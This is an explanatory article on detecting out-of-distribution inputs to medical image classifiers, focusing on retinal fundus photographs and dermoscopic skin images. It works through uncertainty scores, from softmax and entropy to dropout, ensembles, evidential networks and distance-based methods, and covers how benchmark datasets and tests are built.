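# Detecting unfamiliar medical images with uncertainty scores: fundus photographs, skin lesions and natural-image controls

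## What is an out-of-distribution image, and why does it matter in diagnosis?

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors look for it in photographs of the retina, and researchers have trained neural networks to grade these photographs automatically. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels on many example photographs as closely as possible. The trained network then gives an answer for any picture that fits its input format, even one unlike the training examples. A picture of a different kind from those examples is called out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD detection is the attempt to notice such pictures so that a person can deal with them.

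In *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2020) ran tests on a public collection of retinal photographs, each graded from 0 to 4 for retinopathy. Suppose a network trained on that collection is given four new pictures: a blurred photograph of a retina, a sharp one showing an eye disease absent from the training set, one taken with a make of camera that the training hospitals did not own, and a picture of a truck. It returns a grade for all four. Nobody would act on the truck's grade. The other three are more worrying because they look like any other grade in a patient's file.

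Photographs of this kind are called fundus photographs, after the fundus, the inner surface at the back of the eye. Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, describe them as flat projections of that surface, suited to mass screening because taking them is non-invasive. Clinicians also use them to diagnose glaucoma and other eye diseases, so a retinopathy grader will eventually encounter eyes with other conditions. A dermoscopic image is a magnified, strongly lit close-up of the skin, with surface reflection suppressed to show deeper structures. Dermatologists use it to examine moles and possible melanomas.

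### Why the network always answers

The last layer of a retinopathy grader produces five numbers, one per grade, known as logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If the logits are z₀ to z₄, the probability of grade k is

p(k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₀) + exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃) + exp(z₄)].

For example, logits of 2, 0.5, 0, −1 and −1 give probabilities of about 0.69, 0.15, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.03, and the network reports grade 0. The five probabilities always add up to 1 (apart from rounding), so none is left for "this is not a retina", and at least one grade must get a fifth or more. Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, so subtracting 10 from all five leaves every probability unchanged. A picture that produces weak responses for every grade can therefore get the same confident answer as a clear example of one grade.

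A threshold on the top probability can catch an unfamiliar image if the network spreads its probability evenly across the classes. Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that this works for only a small fraction of unknown inputs in networks trained on everyday objects. In one of their examples, the network assigned a photograph of rocks to the class "baseball". Adding an "other" class to the training data helps with the kinds of unfamiliar images someone thought to collect, but nobody can collect examples of everything else.

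In a public competition, the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC, 2019) gave entrants 25,331 dermoscopic images in eight diagnostic categories and asked them to sort test images into nine. The training data had no examples of the ninth category, "None of the others". Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) analysed the results in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*. On images from categories missing from the training data, human experts were right 26% of the time and the algorithms 6%. The 25 best algorithms labelled 47.1% of those images as malignant, which in a clinic would lead to many needless biopsies. The organisers had announced the extra class in advance, so the teams had good reason to prepare for it.

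### Kinds of difference

An image is in-distribution if it comes from the same kind of data as the training images. The standard formulation, set out in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), treats the training set as a sample from a joint probability distribution P(X, Y) over images X and labels Y. This distribution can change in two ways. Under covariate shift, the images look different, so P(X) changes, but the classes keep their meaning, as with the blurred photograph and the one from a new camera. Under semantic shift, an image belongs to a class absent from training, as the truck does, and P(Y) changes along with P(X).

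The distinction matters because the network should respond differently in the two situations. A retina photographed with a new camera still has a correct grade, and a good network should assign it, but a picture of a truck has no correct grade. Most research on OOD detection therefore concentrates on semantic shift and leaves covariate shift to research on robustness. Yang and colleagues allow an exception for high-risk applications such as medical image classification, where they say a model should refuse any image that deviates from the training data at all. Few clinics could follow such a strict rule, since no two hospitals photograph eyes in quite the same way.

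The wording of the labels decides whether the photograph with an unseen disease is a semantic shift. Suppose the eye has glaucoma but no retinopathy. If grade 0 means "no diabetic retinopathy", then 0 is the right answer and no new class has appeared. However, Cao and colleagues merged the five grades into two, with 0 as "healthy" and 1 to 4 as "unhealthy". Under those labels, an answer of "healthy" is false, and the patient's glaucoma goes untreated. Each test therefore has to state which difference counts.

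Researchers also sort OOD images by how far they lie from the training data. Near-OOD images closely resemble the training data, such as images from another camera or of an unseen disease. Far-OOD images, such as the truck, are plainly different. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, note that studies divide this spectrum quite differently. In practice, images are often called "near" simply because they are hard to detect.

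Cao and colleagues took a more practical route and asked how an unsuitable image comes to reach a diagnostic network in the first place. They arrived at three categories:

- Input unrelated to the task. This covers everyday pictures and also medical images of the wrong sort, such as a wrist X-ray fed to a network trained on chest X-rays. For their fundus network they used handwritten digits, small photographs of everyday objects and random noise, among other things.
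- Input that somebody prepared wrongly. Blur, poor contrast, the wrong view of the body and faulty file processing all belong here, as do changes in the procedure for taking the image. The fundus examples came from a collection whose makers had marked photographs as good, bad or outlier.
- Input missing from the training set through selection bias, typically a disease that nobody included. For the fundus network this meant photographs from a glaucoma collection.

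The categories suggest different responses. A clinic would discard the unrelated picture, retake the bad photograph and refer the patient with the unseen disease to a specialist. Some cases fit the categories poorly. For example, images from a new camera are classed as wrongly prepared because the procedure has changed, although nobody has made a mistake.

Hong and colleagues object to the division into covariate and semantic shift for a different reason. A low-contrast chest X-ray and a CT slice of the same patient's chest both keep the patient's diagnosis, so by the textbook definition both are covariate shifts. But a network trained on X-rays has a fair chance of reading the low-contrast X-ray correctly and no chance with the CT slice. They therefore add the term "contextual shift" for a change in the type of imaging or the part of the body. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues,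 2025), a set of medical tests covering tissue slides, endoscopy and brain scans, keeps the older terms but adapts them. It counts a change of context as near-OOD if the change is large enough that unreliable answers would be expected. It classes milder changes that don't affect the labels, such as a different scanner, as "covariate-shifted in-distribution" data.

The four pictures from the opening example fall out as follows when one applies these schemes to them.

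| Picture | Kind of shift | Distance | Cao and colleagues | Gutbrod and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred fundus photograph | Covariate | Near-OOD | Wrongly prepared | Covariate-shifted in-distribution |
| Unseen eye disease | Semantic, if 0 means "healthy" | Near-OOD | Missing through selection bias | Near-OOD |
| Another camera | Covariate | Near-OOD | Wrongly prepared (changed procedure) | Covariate-shifted in-distribution |
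| Truck | Semantic | Far-OOD | Unrelated | Far-OOD |

### Wrong, ambiguous or unfamiliar

An uncertainty score is a number computed from a network's outputs or internal responses and meant to rise when the prediction is less trustworthy. When the score crosses a threshold, the system raises an alarm. The alarm may mean that the grade is wrong, the image is ambiguous, or the image is unfamiliar, and any of these can happen without the other two.

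An image can be wrongly graded, ambiguous or unfamiliar without being all three. The network can give the wrong grade to a sharp, ordinary photograph from one of the training hospitals. An eye on the border between grades 1 and 2, over which two specialists would disagree, is ambiguous, but the training set may hold hundreds like it and the network may well give the grade on file. A clear photograph from a new camera that the network grades correctly is only unfamiliar. A photograph of a truck is unfamiliar and its grade is wrong, but it is not ambiguous.

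In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a network's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and argue that a monitor should reject everything outside that set. They treat OOD detection as an imperfect substitute for this task. Even a perfect OOD detector would reject a correctly graded photograph from a new camera and accept a wrongly graded one from the training hospital, because the second image is familiar. Anyone with labelled images can directly measure how well a monitor meets their goal, but some doctors will dislike that a correct grade on a hopelessly blurred photograph counts as safe.

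Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones. An uncertainty score taken from the softmax output measures how uncertain the network is about which known class to choose, not whether the image comes from the same source as the training data. Their example is a network trained to tell cats from dogs, which may classify an aeroplane with great confidence if the aeroplane shares a feature that separates cats from dogs. Similarly, a disease absent from the training data might leave bright spots on a fundus photograph like those of advanced retinopathy. The network would then assign a grade with high confidence, and the uncertainty score would be low. An image on the border between grades 1 and 2 would get a high score even though it is familiar.

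This distinction roughly matches an older one in statistics, between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the image itself, and more training data would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data could reduce it. Hong and colleagues write the total as the sum of the two, then split the epistemic part into the model's shortcomings on data like its training set and the mismatch between a new image and that set. Only the mismatch concerns OOD images, since a rare grade with a handful of training examples can produce high epistemic uncertainty while being entirely in-distribution.

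A blurred photograph can cause both kinds of uncertainty. Further training cannot recover the detail lost to blur, so the uncertainty from that loss is aleatoric. If every training photograph was sharp, the blurred one is also unfamiliar, which adds epistemic uncertainty. Adding blurred photographs to the training set would remove only the epistemic uncertainty.

A single uncertainty score can easily confuse ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) reports an experiment in which the familiar images were handwritten digits, some deliberately drawn so that they could plausibly be read in more than one way, and the unfamiliar images were pictures of clothing. The score was softmax entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes. The clothing and the ambiguous digits scored in much the same range, so no threshold could separate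 them. A different score, computed from the network's internal responses, did separate them, but only when the network's design included suitable constraints. It failed with two standard designs. The same confusion can arise with retinal photographs, because entropy measures how widely the probability is spread, whatever the picture shows.

### No fixed boundary

Nothing in an image marks it as OOD. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this by brightening small photographs of everyday objects in steps. Their network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, then 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as they raised the brightness factor to 2, 3 and 4, but there is no clear step at which the images became OOD. Strictly speaking, they remark, only the training images are indisputably in-distribution. One could call a set of images OOD once accuracy on it drops below an agreed figure. That definition is clear,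 but it depends on the network and applies to whole sets of images, so it can't be used to decide whether a single patient's image is OOD.

Suppose a hospital replaces its fundus camera and the network is just as accurate on the new pictures. In a test that labels those pictures OOD, a detector that flags them all gets a perfect score. In the hospital, the same detector would send every patient to a human grader, so the network would save no work.

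However, accuracy can fall after such a change. The 2026 review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* reports that the best algorithm in the 2019 skin competition had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates over the classes) of 82.0% on familiar data and 58.8% on a set chosen to better reflect the variety of clinical images. Diagnoses absent from training were particularly difficult, so different cameras may explain only part of the fall. Gutbrod and colleagues think detectors should have to pick out changes of scanner because medical training sets are often small and a network that generalises well may not be achievable. An alarm on the new camera is useful if accuracy has dropped but otherwise a nuisance. The hospital can find out whether accuracy has dropped only by comparing the network's grades with a specialist's on photographs from that camera.

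## How is an uncertainty score computed?

The simplest uncertainty score needs nothing beyond the probabilities that a network already produces. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the highest softmax probability to pick out images that a network had got wrong or had never been trained for. Turned round so that it rises with uncertainty, the score is

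u = 1 − max_k p(k).

In the five-grade example above, the top probability was 0.69, so the score is 0.31. With five classes the score can't go above 0.8, since the top probability is at least 0.2.

Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against reading the top probability as the chance of being right. Because softmax is exponential, small increases in a logit can change the probabilities a lot. With two classes, a gap of 2 between the logits gives a top probability of 88%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%. The top probability can still be a useful score for detection, because unfamiliar images only need to score lower than familiar ones. If real digits mostly scored 98% or more, a threshold of 95% would catch much of the noise.

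### Entropy

The highest probability ignores how the network divides the rest. Predictive entropy takes all the classes into account:

H(p) = −Σ_k p(k) log₂ p(k).

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. The maximum is 1 bit for two classes and 2.32 bits for five. The five-grade example has an entropy of about 1.44 bits.

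Suppose a model gives one photograph probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for two neighbouring grades and zero for the others, and gives another photograph 0.6 for one grade and 0.1 for each of the other four. The score based on the highest probability is 0.4 for both, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.77 bits, so the second photograph is much more uncertain when measured by entropy. In practice, the choice of score often matters little. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a measure closely related to entropy and got results similar to those from the highest probability. With only two classes, such as "healthy" and "diseased", the two scores rank all images identically because both depend only on how far the probability is from 0.5.

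### Repeated predictions

Both scores take the network's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, as settled. But many other sets of weights would fit the training photographs about as well, and some of them might give a different answer for a new image. The Bayesian approach averages over all of them:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Here x is the image, y the class, D the training data and θ the weights, and p(θ | D) is how plausible each set of weights is given the training data. This integral is infeasible to compute exactly for a deep network, so practical methods sample a few sets of weights and compare their predictions. *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* (Kurz, Hauser and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 22 studies, which mostly used two sampling methods, Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles.

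Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each training step, which helps prevent the network from fitting the training images too closely. Normally all the units are on when the network is in use. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random during use and runs the same image through the network many times, so each pass acts as a slightly different network.

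Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, applied the method to diabetic retinopathy with T = 100 passes per photograph. If p_t is the probability of disease in pass t, the mean and standard deviation are

μ = (1/T) Σ_t p_t

σ = √[ (1/(T − 1)) Σ_t (p_t − μ)² ].

The mean gives the diagnosis, and the standard deviation is the uncertainty score. The paper prints the standard deviation's factor 1/(T − 1) outside the square root, but the values it reports are too large for that version. The network correctly classified one photograph as healthy, with a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14. It wrongly classified another as diseased, with a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27.

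The position of the dropout layers also matters. Leibig and colleagues placed one after every convolutional layer (a layer that scans the image for local patterns), with a 20% chance of switching off each unit. Xu and Fan (2026), in *CUPID*, compared their own method with a version that had a single dropout layer at the end of the network, a rate of 3% and ten passes. Everything before that layer is the same on each pass, so the spread can only reflect how the network uses features it has already extracted. Both versions are called Monte Carlo dropout, but a poor result for one needn't apply to the other.

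A deep ensemble consists of several networks that researchers train separately on the same task. As *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains, the ensemble's prediction is the average of its M members' probabilities:

p̄(k) = (1/M) Σ_m p_m(k).

Disagreement between ensemble members serves as an uncertainty score, as the spread between dropout passes does. Some of the studies that Kurz and colleagues reviewed combine the two methods by running dropout passes through every member. Others use one network and compare its predictions for several altered copies of the image.

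### Telling disagreement from ambiguity

Averaging the passes and taking the entropy of the result gives a measure of total uncertainty. It doesn't show whether each pass was unsure or the passes contradicted one another. Mutual information isolates the contradiction by subtracting the average entropy of the individual passes:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t).

For an ensemble, the sum runs over its members. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) interprets the result as how much knowing the correct weights would reduce uncertainty about the label. This result therefore represents epistemic uncertainty, while the subtracted term represents aleatoric uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* calls this difference between entropies "predictive variance", although no variance appears in it.

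An invented example shows how the scores differ. A network sorts fundus photographs into "healthy" and "diseased" and makes four dropout passes over each of three images.

| | Image A | Image B | Image C (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of disease in each pass | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 1 − highest mean probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
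| Entropy of the mean (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.92 | 0 |

Image A might be an eye on the border between the two classes. Every pass gives a probability of 0.5, so the entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. The mean for image B is also 0.5, but each pass gives a confident prediction of 0.99 or 0.01, which has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits. The method needs several passes because any single prediction for image B would look as confident as one for image C. Kurz and colleagues make the related point that ordinary softmax output captures only aleatoric uncertainty.

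Image C is unfamiliar, yet every score in the table is low. It could show the unseen disease whose bright spots resemble those of advanced retinopathy. If every pass relied on those spots, a hundred passes would do no better than four. An ensemble would flag the image only if its members disagreed, and networks trained on the same photographs may well have learned to rely on the same spots. The formulas use only the network's answers, so an unfamiliar image that gets a firm and consistent answer scores as low as a familiar one. How well these scores detect OOD images depends largely on how many of those images get scores like B's and how many get scores like C's.

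Mutual information should suit OOD detection better than entropy does, because unfamiliarity is a form of epistemic uncertainty. A few recent tests outside medical imaging suggest the same. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), mutual information was the more informative score when the familiar images came from CIFAR-100, a set of small everyday photographs in a hundred classes, and the unfamiliar ones came from its ten-class counterpart, CIFAR-10. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that mutual information did best of three measures of epistemic uncertainty when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data. One of the weaker measures depends only on whether the predictions favour the same class, so it is zero even when one prediction gives that class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.51. The same paper cautions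 that the ranking may change with the kind of unfamiliar image.

*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested three uncertainty scores on hospital records instead of images. An ensemble of five networks learned from the records of intensive-care patients and then received records of newborns. The probability that a newborn's record scored higher than an intensive-care patient's was 0.701 for the highest-probability score, 0.752 for mutual information and 0.750 for a score based on variance, where 0.5 would be chance. The newborns' average variance score was 2.72 times that of the intensive-care patients, compared with 2.32 times for mutual information, but variance separated the groups no better because its values spread widely within each group. The experiment involved only one trained ensemble, so the difference of 0.002 between mutual information and variance means little.

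### Networks that output their evidence

Evidential networks are meant to express a lack of knowledge in a single pass. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications*, explain the theory behind them. An ordinary classifier outputs one set of class probabilities. An evidential classifier outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how plausible each possible set of class probabilities is. For K classes it has K parameters, α₁ to α_K, and the density

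Dir(p; α) = [Γ(Σ_k α_k) / Π_k Γ(α_k)] × Π_k p_k^(α_k − 1).

Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The fraction in front only ensures that the total probability is 1. If every parameter equals 1, all sets of class probabilities are equally plausible. Large parameters concentrate the distribution around one set.

The parameters correspond to a belief b_k in each class and a leftover uncertainty u, which together add up to 1. In general α_k = b_k W/u + a_k W, where a_k is the probability of class k before any evidence and W is the weight given to that starting point. If all classes start out equal and W = K, this reduces to

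u = K / Σ_k α_k.

Gao and colleagues give an example with three classes and parameters of 2, 1.2 and 1.2. The parameters sum to 4.4, so the uncertainty score is u = 3/4.4 = 0.68, and the beliefs are 0.23, 0.05 and 0.05. The first class has the highest belief, but there is little evidence for any class.

With two classes, parameters of 50 and 50 give the same mean probability as parameters of 1 and 1, 0.5, but u is 0.02 in the first case and 1 in the second. The first would suit image A, which has plenty of evidence on both sides, and the second would suit a picture with no evidence at all. Softmax output can't express this difference. Image C remains a problem because nothing in the formula stops the network from producing parameters of 99 and 1 for an unfamiliar eye, which give a mean of 0.99 and u = 0.02. The network learned what counts as evidence of disease from familiar photographs,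 and it may count bright spots wherever they appear. Gao and colleagues describe variants that also train on OOD images, but these face the same difficulty as adding an "other" class to the training data.

### CUPID, a module for an existing network

An evidential network has to be trained specifically to estimate uncertainty, which is a drawback if a hospital already has a working network. Xu and Fan designed CUPID as a module that researchers can insert into a trained network without changing its weights. In their medical tests, they placed it near the end of a ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers.

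The insertion point divides the network in two. The earlier layers turn the image into a feature m, a list of numbers that describes it, and the later layers, F, turn m into class probabilities. CUPID receives m and produces two things: an altered feature m′ and a variance σ². The later layers then process m′ as well, and the epistemic score is the resulting change in the output:

U_epistemic = ‖F(m) − F(m′)‖₁.

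The double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences. If the original probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01 and the altered feature gives 0.70 and 0.30, the score is 0.29 + 0.29 = 0.58.

CUPID learns how to alter the feature by minimising the average, over the training images, of

‖F(m) − F(m′)‖₁ − λ₁ ‖m′ − m‖₁.

The first term penalises any change in the answer, and the second rewards a large change in the feature (λ₁, set to 0.01, controls the balance). The module thus learns to alter familiar features as much as it can without changing the answer. The same kind of alteration is meant to change the answer when the image is unfamiliar. Xu and Fan show that the score is roughly the sensitivity of the later layers at that point multiplied by the distance the feature has moved. They expect high sensitivity for familiar images that the network gets wrong, and unusually large movement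 for OOD images.

They also link the score to uncertainty about the network's weights by arguing that altering the input in this way has the same effect as some change to the weights. But their construction works for almost any alteration of the input, so it doesn't establish that the learned alteration reflects the uncertainty that the training data leave about the weights. Support for the score therefore comes mainly from tests.

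The variance σ² serves as the aleatoric score. For each training image, with s = log σ², this part of the module minimises

½ e^(−s) ‖y − F(m′)‖² + ½ s,

where y has a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. For a given squared error, the expression is smallest when σ² equals that error. The module therefore learns to predict from the feature how wrong the network is likely to be. On borderline eyes the errors tend to be large, so the variance should be large too. The same would happen with a rare grade that the network had learned badly, so "aleatoric" is a generous name for a score that predicts error whatever its cause. In Xu and Fan's tests, the epistemic score was better at flagging fundus photographs from other collections, and the aleatoric score at flagging everyday pictures.

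Unlike the scores in the table, CUPID could flag image C, because the answer might change when the module alters the feature. But if the earlier layers turn the unseen disease into much the same feature as advanced retinopathy, the module cannot distinguish the two.

### Distance from the training data

Leibig and colleagues used a toy problem to show why doubt about the answer differs from distance from the data. They trained a small network to separate two classes of points on a plane and mapped the standard deviation of its outputs across dropout passes. The standard deviation was high where alternative boundaries between the classes could run. A point far from all the training data could still get a low score, as image C does, if it lay well to one side of those boundaries. They add that more boundaries are possible in higher dimensions, so more of the space is somewhat uncertain, but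 the pattern still depends on the diagnostic task.

Another approach is to disregard the answer and measure how far the image's feature lies from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance does this while allowing for how much the training features vary in each direction. In its common form for classifiers, the score is the distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = min_c √[ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) ].

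Here z is the feature of the new image, μ_c is the average feature of the training images in class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary, separately and together, within the classes. Suppose there are only two features, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 10 and 1. An image that differs from the class average by 5 in only the first feature has a distance of 0.5, which is not unusual. If it differs by 5 in only the second, the distance is 5, and few training images would be that far from the average. *Image-based Novel Fault Detection with Deep Learning Classifiers using Hierarchical Labels* (2024) includes a version of this score among three leading OOD methods, along with the highest softmax probability.

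Another way to measure unfamiliarity is to use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Leibig and colleagues trained one on the 512 numbers (z) that their retinopathy network computes just before its final layer. The autoencoder reduced these to 128 numbers and then 32, and expanded them back to 128 and then 512. Because only 32 numbers pass through the middle, it has to exploit regularities in its training data. A z without those regularities should come out distorted, so the score is the difference between z and the rebuilt ẑ, for example ‖z − ẑ‖². In their test, this score separated everyday pictures from fundus photographs more clearly than dropout did.

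Either distance score could flag image C even though the network gives a firm answer, but would probably not flag image A, which is ambiguous but familiar. Like CUPID, both scores can miss some unusual images because they use features that the network learned for diagnosis. If the network didn't need a property of the image to grade retinopathy, its features may not reflect an unusual value of that property.

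### What each score costs

The main costs are extra training, extra computation for each patient, and information that the clinic has to store.

| Score | Extra training | Passes per image | Extra storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability or entropy | None | One | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already has suitable dropout layers | Many (10 and 100 in the examples above) | None |
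| Deep ensemble | A full training run for each additional member | One per member | Weights of every additional member |
| Evidential network | A full training run with a different objective | One | None |
| CUPID | The module only | One, plus a second run through the later layers | The module |
| Mahalanobis distance | None, but one pass over the training images | One | Class averages and covariance matrix |
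| Autoencoder error | A small additional network | One | That network |

Mutual information requires almost no computation beyond running the forward passes or ensemble members it compares. The Mahalanobis distance needs the training images only once. For 512 features, its covariance matrix has about 131,000 distinct entries, which is small compared with the number of parameters in an image network. However, inverting the matrix directly requires more training images than features, and a dataset for a rare disease may have too few.

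Xu and Fan timed several methods on fundus photographs. CUPID took about 80 minutes to train and 10 seconds to process the test set. Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes needed no additional training and took 50 seconds on the test set. A Bayesian neural network, which learns a distribution for each weight, took about 15 hours to train and 217 seconds to test. The evidential network took 27 minutes to train and was the fastest to test, at 6 seconds. However, it classified 87.8% of the glaucoma test photographs correctly, compared with 90.9% for the network they attached CUPID to.

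Repeated passes are seldom a serious obstacle for a clinic that examines one patient at a time. Leibig and colleagues ran 100 passes over a photograph in less than 200 milliseconds, on graphics cards that are now old. Access to the network's internal layers may be harder to obtain. A hospital whose product returns only class probabilities can compute the highest probability and the entropy, but not the dropout, CUPID or distance scores, which require that access.

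## How is an out-of-distribution test built and scored?

To compare uncertainty scores, researchers need images that they have already sorted into familiar and unfamiliar. They usually sort by origin: images from the training dataset count as in-distribution, and images from another dataset count as OOD. Xu and Fan tested CUPID as follows:

1. They trained a network to detect glaucoma on 8,000 photographs from GLV2, a collection of 9,540 fundus photographs. Half of the collection shows glaucoma that calls for a referral.
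2. They held out the rest, keeping 770 photographs to check progress during training and 770 for the test.
3. They chose three OOD datasets: two other glaucoma collections, PAPILA and ACRIMA, and the everyday pictures of CIFAR-10.
4. They resized every image to 512 × 512 pixels.
5. They computed an uncertainty score for each image.
6. They measured how well the score separated the familiar photographs from each OOD dataset.

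The familiar group has to consist of held-out photographs because a network tends to give lower uncertainty scores to images it was trained on than to images of new patients from the same hospitals. Including training images would therefore make the detector seem better than it is.

Preprocessing every image the same way removes trivial differences between the groups, such as image size. Anthony and colleagues, for example, normalised every image using the mean and standard deviation of each colour channel across their training images. Normalising each dataset by its own statistics would have removed some of the colour differences that a detector should pick up.

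The same preprocessing can affect two datasets differently. PAPILA's photographs are wider than they are tall, so resizing them to a square squeezes them horizontally. CIFAR-10's pictures are only 32 pixels wide and become blurry when enlarged sixteen times. In both cases, preprocessing makes the OOD images slightly more unfamiliar.

### The main datasets

The same few public collections appear in most tests on fundus photographs and skin lesions.

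| Dataset | Images | Source | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle/EyePACS | About 80,000 | EyePACS, a US screening programme | Retinopathy grade, 0 to 4 |
| Messidor | 1,200 | French hospitals | Retinopathy grade |
| APTOS | 3,662 with public labels | Aravind Eye Hospital, India | Retinopathy grade, 0 to 4 |
| PAPILA | 488 | One hospital in Murcia, Spain | Healthy, glaucoma or suspected glaucoma |
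| ACRIMA | 705 | A Spanish research project | Normal or glaucoma |
| RIGA | 750 | Messidor and two Saudi collections | Outlines of structures in the eye, no diagnosis |
| HAM10000 | 10,015 | Vienna and Queensland | Seven diagnoses |
| ISIC archive | 13,786 in February 2018, many more since | Many contributors | Mostly moles and melanomas in 2018 |

Kaggle, a website for data competitions, released the EyePACS photographs in 2015. *Peripapillary atrophy classification using CNN deep learning for glaucoma screening* reports around 80,000 of them. The Asia Pacific Tele-Ophthalmology Society released APTOS for another competition in 2019. Both collections use the same five grades for retinopathy, so a network trained to grade one can grade the other.

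PAPILA, ACRIMA and RIGA are about glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for signs of it at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The disc's bright centre, called the cup, is often enlarged in glaucoma. In *PAPILA*, Kovalyk, Morales-Sánchez and colleagues (2022) describe photographs of both eyes of 244 patients, all taken with the same model of camera. They excluded patients whose cataracts or damaged corneas prevented a usable photograph. In *CNNs for automatic glaucoma assessment using fundus images*, Diaz-Pinto, Morales and colleagues (2019) report discarding some of ACRIMA's photographs for noise, artefacts or poor contrast. Both collections are therefore cleaner than a busy clinic's photographs, and neither is much use for testing whether a detector catches bad ones.

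RIGA is harder to classify. Cao and colleagues used it to represent an unseen disease for a network trained on the Kaggle photographs. But *Peripapillary atrophy classification* lists 460 of its 750 photographs as coming from Messidor, a collection about retinopathy, the same disease as the training set. The photographs come with outlines of the disc and cup but, as Kovalyk and colleagues point out, no glaucoma diagnosis. A detector that missed many of them may have failed to detect a new hospital, a new disease, or neither.

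HAM10000, one of the dermoscopic image collections in the large ISIC archive, contains images that two clinics collected over 20 years. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset*, gathered images from several kinds of camera and scanned others from film slides. They sorted the lesions into seven classes, which covered more than 95% of the pigmented lesions the two clinics saw in daily practice. The classes vary greatly in size. *Skin cancer classification leveraging multi-directional compact convolutional neural network ensembles* lists 6,705 images of ordinary moles, 1,113 of melanoma and 1,099 of benign keratosis, but only 142 of vascular lesions and 115 of dermatofibroma, a harmless growth.

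That overlap can spoil a test. If researchers trained a network on images from the archive and used HAM10000 as the OOD group, some "unfamiliar" images might be from the training set. Other skin datasets overlap too. When *Melanoma segmentation using deep learning with test-time augmentations and conditional random fields* merged the training images of the 2016 and 2017 ISIC competitions, removing duplicates reduced the 2,900 images to 2,150. Matching identification numbers does not catch every duplicate. *Early-Stage Melanoma Benchmark Dataset* found 146 that way when it compared its images with the ISIC competition sets, and 33 more with a program that compares the images themselves.

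Overlap can also occur within a single dataset. HAM10000 includes several images of some lesions, taken at different magnifications, from different angles or with different cameras. A random split could put one image of a mole in the training set and another in the test set, where it would look more familiar than a new patient's mole. Researchers can avoid this by keeping all images of a lesion on the same side of the split. With PAPILA, they should also keep the images of a patient's two eyes together.

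### Which images count as OOD?

Whether a dataset's images are OOD depends on the training set, as do the differences that a test can measure.

| Training images | OOD images | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle/EyePACS | APTOS | Hospitals and cameras (covariate shift) |
| Kaggle/EyePACS | PAPILA | Hospital and camera, plus a disease outside the labels |
| GLV2 | PAPILA | Hospital and camera (covariate shift) |
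| Messidor | RIGA | Nothing for 460 photographs, hospital and camera for 290 |
| HAM10000 without vascular lesions | The vascular lesions | Diagnosis (semantic shift) |
| ISIC images without ink or colour charts | ISIC images with ink or colour charts | Objects in the picture (covariate shift) |

PAPILA appears twice as an out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset. It adds a new disease for a network that grades retinopathy, but only a new source of photographs for Xu and Fan's network, which already detects glaucoma. An AUROC for "PAPILA as OOD" therefore means little without knowing the training set.

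The last two rows each use a single source of images. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, recommend this approach for hospital records. They suggest either withholding patients with a certain disease from training or using patients whom the study's own rules excluded as the OOD group. A test on skin images could similarly use images rejected from a dataset. Tschandl and colleagues, for example, removed blurred images, images with gel bubbles over the lesion, and lesions without any pigment, all of which a dermatologist will eventually see.

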